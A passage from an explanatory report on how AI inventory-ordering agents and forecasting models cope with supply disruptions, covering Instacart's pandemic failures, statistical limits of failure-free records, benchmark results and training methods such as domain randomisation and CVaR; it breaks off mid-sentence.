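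### The model failures of early 2020

When COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020, many forecasting and stock models became unreliable within weeks. The best-documented case is Instacart, an American company whose shoppers collect groceries from other firms' stores. Instacart doesn't control those stores' stock, so it uses a model to predict whether each item will be on the shelf.

Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a metric for how many items shoppers found dropped from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. Instacart's availability model had learned from a time when customers bought toilet paper only occasionally, but now they were clearing the shelves. VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems* reports a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found, but dates it to the beginning of March. Both figures probably reflect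 stock shortages as well as bad predictions, so it is uncertain how much of the drop the model caused. But Instacart confirmed in a later account that the gap between predicted and actual availability grew.

At first, the company mostly made the model rely on newer data. According to Vanian, it cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. Its machine learning director described this as a trade-off between how much data the model used and how recent the data was. By 9 June, the metric had recovered to about 85%, still below its pre-pandemic level.

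Instacart then made more lasting changes. It explains that its models respond slowly to abrupt shifts because they need many observations, so it added adjustable thresholds for how likely an item must be to be in stock before customers can order it. Staff can change these for one retailer, region or type of product without retraining anything. Instacart later replaced the model with one that works on three timescales. The first part estimates an item's typical availability from 7 to 180 days of data, the second measures recent departures from it, and the third uses the latest reports from shoppers in the store. Only about 1% of items have reports recent enough for the third part. The company reports better results, but its account still shows spikes in cancelled orders, though smaller ones, during later crises, including floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula.

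Evidence from other companies is more limited. The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don’t work* (2020) reported that the pandemic had disrupted the program that helps Walmart's managers predict how many diapers and garden hoses they need. *New behaviors derail old training*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inventory trackers among the AI systems that had trouble with the new shopping habits. A consultant told Gizmodo that the models' training data may not have included such spikes in demand, which is plausible, though his firm sells AI services.

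Smaller surges can cause the same kind of error. Inside Retail reports that Amazon kept finding forecast errors for clear backpacks in different parts of the United States. Its algorithm did not account for Taylor Swift's concert tour, where stadiums allowed only clear bags.

Most of these systems forecast demand or availability. At Walmart, managers could still disregard a forecast that made no sense. An agent that places orders by itself would act on a bad forecast and order too much or too little stock, unless something else stopped it.

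### Written rules can fail too

Simple written rules can fail too. Barati and Hu point out that a rule that works well when demand is steady, lead times are short and customers wait may fail when demand jumps, customers leave or the network changes.

Policy A did better only because the wholesaler eventually delivered everything. Suppose instead that the wholesaler cancels every order from the six-week closure, and the shops' software doesn't register the cancellations. When the road reopens, customers are waiting for 400 bottles, and policy A still counts 600 as on their way. It calculates a stock position of 200 and orders 100. That only covers the new week's sales, so the backlog stays at 400 that week and every week after. Policy B ignores undelivered orders, so it orders 700 and clears the backlog within a week. So which policy is faulty depends on what the wholesaler does with old orders,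 and normal weeks contain no evidence about that either.

Barati and Hu call goods that a buyer requested but the supplier never shipped "phantom inventory". It can't occur in their benchmark, which shows agents only the orders that suppliers have filled. A real firm's software may also count unfilled orders, and a trained policy that receives that figure could wrongly expect those goods to arrive.

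A written rule is usually easier to repair than a trained network. A planner who sees the backlog stuck at 400 can check each term of policy A's formula, find the 600 bottles that will never arrive and delete them. Policy A then orders 700, the same as policy B. Correcting a trained network's input is just as easy, but nobody can tell in advance how its order will change.

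## What can a record of normal operation prove?

Nobody can work out what a trained network would order during a closure by reading its parameters, so firms mostly judge an agent by its record. If that record contains no disaster, disruptions may be rare, the agent may handle them well, or the firm may have been lucky. A firm can calculate how far luck could explain a clean record, and with the ten or twenty years of data it might have, luck could explain a great deal.

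### Years without a disruption

Suppose closures happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then

P(no closure in T years) = e^(−λT)

A high rate makes a long quiet run unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

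95% upper bound on the rate = 3 ÷ T per year

After ten years without a closure, the true rate could therefore still be 0.3 a year, or about one closure every three years. The shops would need about 300 years without a closure to claim that closures happen less than once in 100 years. The lean policy in the last section was cheaper than the buffered one only if closures happened less than once in 31 years, and showing that would take more than 90 years without a closure.

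This bound is the highest rate consistent with the record, and the true rate may be much lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derive a middle estimate for an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without one is T ÷ (T + t). After ten years without a closure, the chance of another ten without one is 50%, and the chance of a closure within the next year is about 9%.

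At McKinsey's average of one disruption of a month or longer every 3.7 years, about 7% of firms would still go ten years without one by chance. Such a firm might naturally credit its suppliers or its software.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, but a war like the one that closed the Strait of Hormuz can change it within days. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because it shows what a record could support in the best possible conditions. A record that is too short to support a claim under those conditions is also too short in practice.

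### Disruptions the agent has come through

Some firms do have disruptions on record. Suppose an agent has been through n independent disruptions and handled all of them acceptably. If p is the chance that it fails in any one of them, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Disruptions handled without a failure | Chance of failure still possible | Years this takes, at one disruption every 3.7 years |
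|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4 |
| 5 | 45% | 19 |
| 10 | 26% | 37 |
| 29 | 10% | 107 |
| 59 | 5% | 218 |

After five successes, then, the agent might still fail in almost every second disruption.

Even that is generous, because a factory fire and a closed strait test an agent in different ways. The agent has probably also changed between disruptions. A firm that retrains as often as Alibaba would hardly ever have the same version in charge for two long disruptions. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with software repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to become confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time without a failure.

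The firm also needs to know who made the decisions. If a planner overrode the agent in the third week of a closure, a good outcome is poor evidence about the agent. Engineers who assess self-driving cars have this problem whenever a safety monitor brakes. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, using a model that may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad also find that records that count failures without noting their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. An ordering record would have the same gap if it counted bad weeks without noting whether the agent had ordered too much or too little.

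### Ten thousand products and three ports

A large retailer might hope to make up for having few years of data by tracking many products at once. Ten thousand products over five years make 50,000 product-years. If those were 50,000 independent years, a record with no events would put the upper bound at 0.00006 events a year, or one in about 17,000 years.

They are independent only for events that strike one product at a time. Suppose the products come from 40 factories and pass through three ports, and that nothing on this list happened in the five years:

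| Event | Independent exposure | Rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A recall of one product | 50,000 product-years | Once in 17,000 years per product |
| A fire at one factory | 200 factory-years | Once in 67 years per factory |
| The closure of one port | 15 port-years | Once in 5 years per port |
| A pandemic that affects everything | 5 years | Once in 20 months |

So the same record is strong evidence that recalls are rare but almost no evidence about pandemics. Adding another 10,000 products from the same factories would strengthen only the evidence in the top row.

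Likewise, if a port closes and the agent handles all 10,000 products well, that is evidence from only one closure. Since the products would have started with different amounts of stock, the firm learns that the agent can cope with a range of starting stock levels, but only for one length of closure, one pattern of demand and one supplier response.

Buying a second agent from another vendor as a check on the first doesn't make their failures independent either. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs to software are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, a separately written program is more likely to fail on it too. In the experiments they cite, combining several versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical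 Real-Time Software* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failure rates have to be extremely low. If both vendors trained their agents on quiet years, the agents might well have the same weakness.

### What safety engineers concluded about testing

Safety engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents managed orders. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior beliefs would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds to a billion more. NASA's Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. If engineers tested 10,000 copies of it around the clock, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

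*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, does the calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above for n disruptions, with miles in place of disruptions, a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

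On the mailing list, Derek Jones objected that a fleet of 100 was an arbitrary choice. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that this would show whether a car already in mass use had been safe, but regulators have to decide before they allow mass use. A larger fleet has a further limit for ordering agents, because a thousand firms using the same agent would go through many separate factory fires but the same pandemic.

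In other respects, ordering agents are an easier case than airliners. Their failures mostly cost money, and a firm might accept one very bad failure in a century. Showing that an agent meets that standard would take 30 times as much evidence as ten years without such a failure, whereas aircraft tests fall short of the evidence airliners need by a factor of many thousands.

Butler and Finelli also allow an exception that seems to fit ordering agents. If a system makes decisions slowly and a test runs much faster than real time, engineers can reach even very strict targets. In their example, testing takes more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.32 years for one that receives one input a day and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second. An agent that orders once a day or once a week could therefore go through centuries of simulated trading in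 an afternoon.

But such a test is only informative if the simulated weeks resemble the real ones, including the disruptions. According to Littlewood and Strigini, tests can support a prediction only if the test cases represent the inputs the program will receive in use. Someone also has to determine whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program. So fast simulation can supply enough simulated years, but the result then depends on how well the simulator's designers understand disruptions.

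### When earlier evidence helps

All of these figures leave out what people knew before the record began. A firm that installs an agent has usually tested it and has some reason to trust it. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and revising those probabilities as evidence comes in.

Hardly anyone can defend a complete set of starting probabilities. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor mainly for a level of confidence that the system already meets a strict target. Their method uses the least favourable starting probabilities consistent with that confidence. An assessor who is 90% confident that a car is already 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as they are,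 compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

The formula works for disruptions too. Suppose a firm wants 95% confidence that its agent fails in fewer than one disruption in ten. With no earlier evidence, it needs 29 disruptions without a failure. If the firm is 90% confident from the start that the agent fails in at most one disruption in 100, it needs eight. If it is only 10% confident of this, it needs 54. At one disruption every 3.7 years, even eight would take about 30 years to collect.

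The starting confidence needs its own evidence, which Zhao and colleagues suggest could come from simulation or from verifying a simple, separate safety system. Without that evidence, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to claim a median of a million hours to the next failure but can test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe the claim before the test starts. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, no amount of failure-free operation can support a claim stricter than the target in the starting belief.

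Because disruptions are rare, a firm would like to use its many normal weeks as evidence of how its agent would handle them. Zhao and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, all the old miles count and the car needs no more testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million new miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones.

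Both calculations assume that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. For an ordering agent, a disruption is almost always worse than a normal week, so the method gives no reason to count even a large number of normal weeks as evidence about closures.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

A firm with no long closures on record may still have recorded many short delays. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses moderately large events to estimate how often much larger ones happen. Insurers use it to model losses from storms and fires, and *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) applies it to climate-related losses and deaths.

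The analyst chooses a high threshold u and looks only at the events above it. According to *ExGAN* (2020), a common choice is around the 95th percentile. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which an event exceeds a high enough threshold approximately follows one formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how quickly large events become rare. If ξ is negative, events have a maximum size. If it is zero, the formula becomes an exponential curve, and very large events are extremely rare. If it is positive, the far end of the distribution is close to a power law:

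P(event larger than x) ≈ C × x^(−α), with α = 1/ξ

The number α is the tail exponent. An event ten times larger is 10^α times rarer, which means 10 times rarer if α is 1 and 100 times rarer if α is 2.

Suppose the shops have a delay of more than one week about once a year, and that longer delays follow the power law. Delays of more than ten weeks then come once in 10 years if the exponent is 1, and once in 100 years if it is 2. For delays of more than six weeks, the intervals are 6 and 36 years. The break-even point between the lean and buffered policies, 31 years, lies between those two figures, so the exponent alone could decide which policy the firm should prefer.

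A firm will rarely have enough data of its own to estimate the exponent α precisely. In ten years the shops would collect about ten delays above the threshold. The standard error of the usual estimate of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of delays, so an estimate of 1.5 from ten delays is consistent with any value from about 0.6 to 2.4.

Other fields don't narrow the range much. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) collects published exponents of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for some wind losses, and 1 to 2 for most major damage insurance. At an exponent of 1 or below, the model's average loss is infinite. The average recorded loss then tends to keep rising as the record gets longer, because a single new loss can exceed all the earlier ones combined. Real losses have a limit, since a firm can't lose more than it has, but that limit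 may be far beyond any loss on record.

The choice of model can matter even more than the exponent. *The full-tails gamma distribution applied to model extreme values* (2012) fits two models to the same set of losses from external fraud. For the loss that only one event in 1,000 exceeds, the first model gives 6.95 million and the second 3,930. The evidence favoured the second model, but not by much (p = 0.042).

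The largest events may also not belong on the same curve as the smaller ones. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* raises the possibility that they are outliers with different causes. That seems likely for closures. Most short delays come from weather and congestion, but Hormuz closed because of a war, and a record of those delays contains little information about how often wars happen.

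Even a perfect curve for delays would leave out the agent's response to them. Policy B from the last section, which had 1,500 excess bottles after a six-week closure, would have 6,600 after a 12-week one. The excess grows roughly with the square of the closure's length, so if closure lengths have a tail exponent of 2, policy B's excess stock has an exponent of about 1. The agent would turn a moderate risk into a severe one, and its record of normal weeks would not show this.

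The theory also assumes that larger events differ from smaller ones only in size. But a closed route, an export ban or rationing changes what happens when a firm places an order, and a curve of delivery times can't represent that change. A firm can extrapolate its waiting time from that curve only if the goods will eventually arrive.

### Forecasting the next disruption

Another approach is to estimate the chance of a disruption from current news instead of the firm's own past. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) trains a language model to do this. Every month, the model receives recent news articles and the latest values of a disruption index for one country or type of product, and gives the probability of a "shock" in the following month. A shock is a rise in the index of at least one standard deviation of its past monthly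 changes. Other researchers had built the indexes from trade data, for 25 countries and 88 types of product.

The training set has 4,972 such questions, from January 2022 to September 2025. The researchers train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for giving a high probability to what then happened. They test it on 452 questions from October 2025 to January 2026.

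| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Shocks among the top 10% of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 0.053 | 35% |
| Constant forecast at the historical rate | 0.095 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 9% |
| The same model before training | 0.143 | 0.174 | 13% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a shock as 1 and no shock as 0. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, shocks follow about 30% of its 30% forecasts.

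The training helped. Without it, both language models had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who gave the same probability every time. The trained model's figure in the last column corresponds to about 16 real shocks among its 46 highest forecasts. A random selection of 46 would have included about five. Around 30 of the 47 shocks in the test fell outside the model's 46 highest forecasts.

One reason for caution is that all three authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the method, and so have a commercial interest in the result, though they have published the test data for others to check. They report no comparison with an ordinary statistical model that uses only the index's own history, so it is unclear how much the news added. The 452 questions cover only four months, and one event can move many of the indexes at once, so the effective sample is smaller than 452.

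The scores are also evidence about fairly ordinary bad months, not rare disruptions. Shocks followed 15% of the training questions, or about one month in seven. The researchers left out the years before 2022 to avoid the pandemic's extreme volatility, and their last forecasts date from the month before the war that closed Hormuz.

A forecaster that predicted rare closures well would still not place any orders. It is trained to give accurate probabilities, and the study does not measure stock, orders or costs. A warning one month ahead may come too late for goods that spend more than a month at sea. If many buyers act on the same warning, their extra orders can cause the rationing they hoped to avoid. Even if a six-week closure were forecast with certainty, policy B would still order 2,100 bottles during it, because its formula has no term for a forecast.

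## How do trained ordering policies fare outside their training conditions?

Researchers can use a simulator to train a policy under one kind of demand, run it under another and measure how much profit it loses. Barati and Hu do this in gym-invmgmt, their May 2026 benchmark, which tests trained policies, written rules and planning programs on the same simulated supply chains.

### Steady and changing demand

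The benchmark has two supply chains: a simple line, and a network in which three factories supply two distributors and one retailer. Demand may be steady, follow a trend with seasonal swings, follow that pattern with a sudden jump added, or repeat a volatile 30-day stretch of real Walmart sales. When stock runs out, customers wait in some scenarios and leave in others. In eight scenarios, shortages also reduce later demand. Barati and Hu combine these settings into 22 core scenarios and run every method ten times in each, with different random draws.

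An agent's score is its profit as a percentage of the profit an oracle makes. The oracle is a planning program that is given all future demand before it places its first order.

| Method | Steady demand (4 scenarios) | Changing demand (10) | Demand that falls after shortages (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming with demand information | 97 | 99 | 89 |
| DAgger-B, an imitation policy | 95 | 33 | 59 |
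| Stochastic programming from past sales only | 92 | 61 | 58 |
| Residual, a written rule with a learned correction | 87 | 68 | 73 |
| (s, S), a written rule | 86 | 51 | 61 |
| PPO-MLP, a trained policy | 77 | 56 | 62 |
| PPO-Transformer, a trained policy | 74 | 77 | 71 |

How well a method did under steady demand was a poor guide to how it did under other conditions. Of the 18 methods in the main comparison, DAgger-B ranked second under steady demand but second to last under changing demand. PPO-Transformer ranked 15th under steady demand and second under changing demand.

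Scores vary widely between scenarios. Under changing demand, the (s, S) rule's scores have a standard deviation of 32 points. The last column is harder to compare with the others because future demand there depends on the agent's own shortages and the oracle is only approximate. At the benchmark's settings, customer goodwill shrinks in the long run unless at least 91% of periods pass without any shortage, so a policy that fills most orders can still slowly lose its customers.

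### What each method knew about demand

DAgger-B's training is meant to broaden the narrow range of situations an imitator sees. The learner places orders itself, the expert supplies the right order for each resulting situation, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. But all those situations arise under the training demand. Barati and Hu call its results under steady demand "in-distribution", which implies that it trained on such demand. They also report that it stays close to the oracle on the Walmart sales. The drop to 33 must therefore come from the other eight scenarios, which include trends, seasonal patterns and jumps in demand.

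The scores of written rules fell too. The (s, S) rule waits until the stock position drops to a level s, then orders enough to raise it to S. The version in the table estimates demand from past sales, so s and S lag behind when demand trends or jumps. Three other rules that rely on past sales lost between 34 and 39 points. A firm would therefore gain little protection by replacing its trained network with a textbook rule that uses the same information.

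Unlike the other two, stochastic programming draws up a tree of possible demand paths in every period and looks for the orders that earn the most on average across the tree. Today's order has to be the same on every branch, since nobody knows yet which branch will come true. The program places that order, then solves the problem again the next period. The version given only past sales fell from 92 to 61. The better-informed version, which receives the path of average future demand, presumably including any jump, scored 99, but nobody could supply that path in advance in a real disruption.

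A simpler planning program that received the same information but planned for a single expected path instead of the tree fell from 80 to 50. Barati and Hu explain that even with the right average, this program can hold far too little stock because it doesn't plan for demand above that average.

The informed program, the best method, is also slow, taking 7.7 seconds for a run of 30 periods compared with 0.23 seconds for PPO-Transformer. At those speeds, a million ordering decisions would take about three days on one machine with the program and about two hours with the network. But a planner who learns that deliveries now take 12 weeks can enter the new figure in the program's model and solve it again. A network may need new training, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

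PPO-Transformer held its score at least in part because it had trained on changing demand. At the start of each training run, the simulator drew a new demand pattern, noise level, rule for unmet demand and goodwill setting. The result shows that a trained policy can handle the kinds of changing demand it was trained on, but it is not evidence that the policy could handle a new kind.

Randomised training can't be the whole explanation, though. PPO-MLP, Residual and two other trained policies had the same training, and their scores fell by 10 to 21 points. SAC, another trained policy, lost money on average even under steady demand.

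All of these policies also received information about current demand. So did a written rule called Echelon-I, which fell by 21 points, no more than PPO-MLP did. The information might therefore account for some of the apparent benefit of randomised training. But two of the trained policies scored about the same overall with and without the information, so for them the training probably mattered more. Barati and Hu also trained many of their policies only once per supply chain, so some of PPO-Transformer's lead may be due to chance.

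These scores don't show how the policies would handle late or missing goods, because lead times in the benchmark never change and raw-material suppliers fill orders of any size. Barati and Hu list disruptions and random lead times among their suggested extensions.

### Moving a policy to a new network

A disruption can also change the supply chain itself, for example when a firm adds an emergency supplier or opens a temporary warehouse. Barati and Hu took a policy trained on the nine-node network and ran it, without further training, on four other networks. It earned 41% to 84% of what a simple written heuristic earned on them, and did better on networks that resembled the original.

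The policy often failed to send goods to the new retail links, so service there collapsed even though the chain as a whole still made money. The policy's neural network produces a fixed number of orders, one for each link in the supply chain it trained on, so it has no dependable way to order along a link added later. Barati and Hu suggest designs that calculate a separate order for every link, however many there are. Without such a design, a firm that monitors only total profit after adding links could miss that some of its shops have run out of stock.

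### Domain randomisation

The benchmark's randomised training is an example of domain randomisation, in which a policy trains in many simulated worlds with randomly chosen settings. In the shampoo business, a designer might let the lead time range from 2 to 12 weeks. At the start of each simulated year, the simulator picks one value. The policy places orders for that year without knowing the value in advance, and the training program adjusts it to lower the average cost over all the worlds:

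minimise over π: average of cost(π, ξ) over worlds ξ drawn from p

Here π is the policy, ξ is one world with all its settings, and p is the distribution from which the simulator draws worlds. The designer chooses p, so the result depends on what the designer thinks could happen and how often.

A policy can lower this average by using one compromise for all the worlds, but that compromise may be expensive. Suppose the eleven lead times are equally likely, the shops sell exactly 100 bottles a week, and a missing bottle costs 0.9 and a spare one 0.1. The best single target is 1,200 bottles, enough to cover a lead time of 11 weeks. If deliveries take two weeks, the shops permanently hold 900 bottles more than they need.

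The policy can also adapt to current conditions. An order that hasn't arrived after two weeks is a sign of a longer lead time, and a policy whose inputs include the age of its open orders can raise its target in response. Randomisation should therefore sacrifice the least performance when a disruption shows up early in the data the agent receives. A policy that sees only its current stock total has to rely on the compromise.

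Designers can also randomise the starting conditions. Maggiar and colleagues wanted a policy to learn when to return surplus stock to the vendor, but a policy that orders sensibly rarely has a surplus to learn from. They therefore began each simulated history with a random amount of stock, up to 20 times average demand. The policy learned broadly the right behaviour, although it could practise returns only in the first period of each history. Designers could train a policy for closures in the same way, by starting some histories with no stock and a long backlog.

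Randomisation can in principle cover all four kinds of disruption described earlier. A lead time of 12 weeks is no longer outside the training range once the simulator draws it, and a simulator that draws storms and hoarding independently will sometimes combine them. To cover a closed route, the simulator needs a setting in which orders produce no deliveries. But someone has to think of each setting beforehand, and combinations quickly become rare as more shocks are involved. If each kind of shock occurs independently in 5% of simulated worlds, any particular three coincide in only one world in 8,000.

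### Disruptions that were in the training data

Li, Cheng and Han (2026), in *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control*, train policies with disruptions to both demand and supply. Their simulated buyer has a cheap supplier that delivers after four periods and an expensive one that delivers immediately. Each backordered unit costs 495 per period, which makes long shortages very expensive.

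In the harder version of the task, the risk of disruption differs from one simulated history to the next. The policy's inputs are its stock, its open orders, the latest demand and whether supply is currently available, but not the risk level. The training histories contain these disruptions, so the study measures how well policies learn to handle a known kind of disruption whose frequency is uncertain.

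Even training the policies proved difficult. The researchers trained nine existing methods five times each and counted a run as collapsed if its final policy cost more than 1,010 per period. PPO, a common method, typically reached a cost of about 21 without disruptions and 75 with them.

| Version of the task | Collapsed training runs, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Without disruptions | 12 |
| With disruptions | 24 |

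When training included disruptions, four of the five PPO runs ended at a cost between 70 and 76, and the fifth at 67,000. One PPO run also failed without disruptions, so they aren't the only cause, but adding them to training doubled the number of failures across the nine methods. A firm that randomises its simulator needs to test the specific trained policy it plans to use, because another policy trained the same way may behave very differently.

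Li and colleagues propose guiding training with a planner. At selected moments, the planner uses a model of the supply chain to simulate the next 1,000 periods for each of the 81 possible pairs of orders. The policy that gathers training data learns from these comparisons and later passes some of what it has learned to the final policy. When trained from scratch, the method avoided collapse in all five runs with disruptions and all five without. Its average cost with disruptions was 72, slightly below PPO's typical 75. Without them it was 45, about twice PPO's typical cost.

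The planner needs a model that already includes the relevant kind of disruption, though it can estimate the frequencies from data. Five runs are also too few to rule out an occasional collapse. The researchers disclose that an AI coding assistant wrote the implementation and that they reviewed only key components of the code, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### The case for a simpler simulator

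Alibaba took the opposite approach and trained DeepStock with fixed lead times. Xie and colleagues admit that such a policy may hold too little stock if real lead times are highly random. But in their experience, the better training that a simple simulator allows outweighs the benefit of more realistic deliveries. Training effort matters to them in practice because a single trial of one group of settings takes about 24 hours.

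DeepStock's results support this view for ordinary delays. In April 2025, it managed all of Alibaba's imported products and 87% of its domestic ones on Tmall, where deliveries didn't keep to a fixed schedule. Compared with a simulation of the company's previous system using the actual lead times, DeepStock cut the average time a unit sat in the warehouse by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts.

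An earlier pilot showed a larger gain of nine and a half days, but Alibaba had picked products with unusually large room for improvement. In a later comparison, imported products spent 20% less time in the warehouse in July and August 2025 than a year before. The researchers chose those months because they are relatively calm.

Alibaba estimates that the April change removed stock worth 350 million yuan, or 7% of an assumed 5 billion. As with Amazon's 12%, no one can tell from a calm period how much of that stock would have been useful in a disruption. Whether a firm should use a simple or a realistic simulator may therefore depend on what it wants the policy to do. Training on simulated closures matters less if a planner takes over whenever deliveries stop, but if the policy has to keep ordering through a closure, a simulator with fixed lead times leaves out the conditions the policy most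 needs to train on.

### Training for the worst case

Randomisation minimises an average, so a rare and very costly world may have little influence on the policy. Worst-case training judges each policy by the conditions under which it does worst:

minimise over π: maximum over P in U of E_P[cost(π)]

U is the set of probability distributions that the designer considers possible, and E_P[cost(π)] is the average cost of policy π if P is the true distribution. In practice, training can alternate between searching U for the distribution under which the current policy costs the most and adjusting the policy to lower its cost under that distribution.

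If a firm thinks there is a 90% chance that closures come once a century and a 10% chance that they come once a decade, the lean policy costs about 107 a week on average and the buffered policy about 111, so ordinary training leads to the lean policy. Worst-case training uses only the once-a-decade rate, at which the lean policy costs 138.5 and the buffered policy 117.7, so it leads to the buffered policy.

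The choice of U matters a great deal. Barati and Hu cite a 1958 model by the economist Herbert Scarf as an early worst-case method in inventory theory. The buyer in this model knows only the average and standard deviation of demand, and prepares for the least favourable distribution that fits both. With b as the cost of a missing unit, h as the cost of a spare one and σ as the standard deviation, the solution is

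reserve = (σ ÷ 2) × (√(b/h) − √(h/b))

For costs of 0.9 and 0.1, the reserve is 1.33 standard deviations, compared with 1.28 in the usual solution for normally distributed demand. The shampoo shops would raise their reserve from 60 bottles to about 62, too little to matter much in a closure. The set contains every demand distribution with the same average and spread as before. An extreme event fits into such a distribution only if it is extremely rare, and then it adds little to the average cost.

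If the designer makes the set too wide, the policy prepares for the most extreme conditions in it, and the business pays for that preparation every week. If the set allowed lead times of a year, the shampoo shops would store about a year's supply.

Worst-case training seems most useful for new combinations. A random simulator may produce a given combination of three shocks once in 8,000 simulated worlds, whereas a search for high-cost worlds can find it directly. The method can also cover values beyond the recorded range, within the limits of the set of worlds it searches. It covers changes in the effect of orders only if the designer has included worlds where orders go unfilled.

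### Training on tail risk

Designers can also keep a single simulator and change what they train the policy to minimise. One option is tail risk, the size and likelihood of the worst outcomes. A common measure of tail risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 95% level is the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes. Designers can train the policy to lower CVaR alone or a mix of CVaR and the average cost across all outcomes.

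The table applies it to the lean and buffered policies over a year, assuming at most one closure per year. In 100 years with one closure, the worst five are the closure year and four normal years.

| Closures in the simulator | Policy | Average cost of a year | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | Lean | 5,400 | 9,200 |
| Once in 100 years | Buffered | 5,760 | 6,520 |
| Never | Lean | 5,200 | 5,200 |
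| Never | Buffered | 5,720 | 5,720 |

When the simulator includes one closure per century, the lean policy scores better on average, but the buffered policy scores better on CVaR, which averages only the worst outcomes. If the simulator has no closures, even its worst years are ordinary, so the lean policy scores better on both measures and training on tail risk does not lead the agent to keep a buffer.

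CVaR is also mathematically connected to worst-case training, because CVaR at 95% equals the highest average cost that can result from making some simulated outcomes up to 20 times as likely and others less likely. This reweighting can make a one-in-100 outcome count for much more, but an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. Training on tail risk alone therefore helps only with rare disruptions that the simulator includes. Combined with randomisation, it can give more weight to long delays or unusual combinations that the simulator already produces.

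Training on CVaR is also slower, because only about one simulated year in 20 counts directly towards the score. Neither gym-invmgmt nor Alibaba's system includes a policy trained on CVaR or for the worst case. The examples here show what each objective rewards, but not how reliably a large network would learn from it.

### Building inventory theory into the policy

Designers can use inventory theory to work out how orders should respond to stock, even in situations that no simulator has produced. DeepStock builds in the order-up-to, or base-stock, rule and has the network set only the target stock level, as a weighted sum of recent sales, older sales and two demand forecasts, plus a constant. If sales and forecasts triple, the target also roughly triples, unless the network changes the weights. This should help when demand rises above the recorded range, but it could also inflate orders during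 a burst of hoarding.

Alibaba tested the effect of these additions by training policies on sales from July to September 2024, then having them order other products from February to April 2025. Without the additions, policies trained with one method, DDPG, did much worse. The share of days on which products were out of stock rose by 10 percentage points, and each unit stayed in the warehouse about six days longer. The additions made much less difference with another method, so their benefit depends on how the network learns. All the results are relative to the best version, so they don't show how much that version's own performance fell when the season changed.

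This approach can still fail when lead times grow. The base-stock form makes the policy subtract bottles already on the road, but the network still sets the target. A network trained on lead times of up to two weeks may not raise the target when deliveries start taking 12 weeks. If the target stayed at 360 bottles, the shops would end every week with customers waiting for 940.

Maggiar and colleagues leave the network free to choose any order, but penalise it during training when it breaks rules that theorists have proved for the best policy. For a business with lead times and customers who don't wait, an extra unit in stock or on the way should never increase today's order, and should reduce it by at most one unit. A unit ordered recently should reduce it at least as much as a unit already on the shelf. The training score becomes

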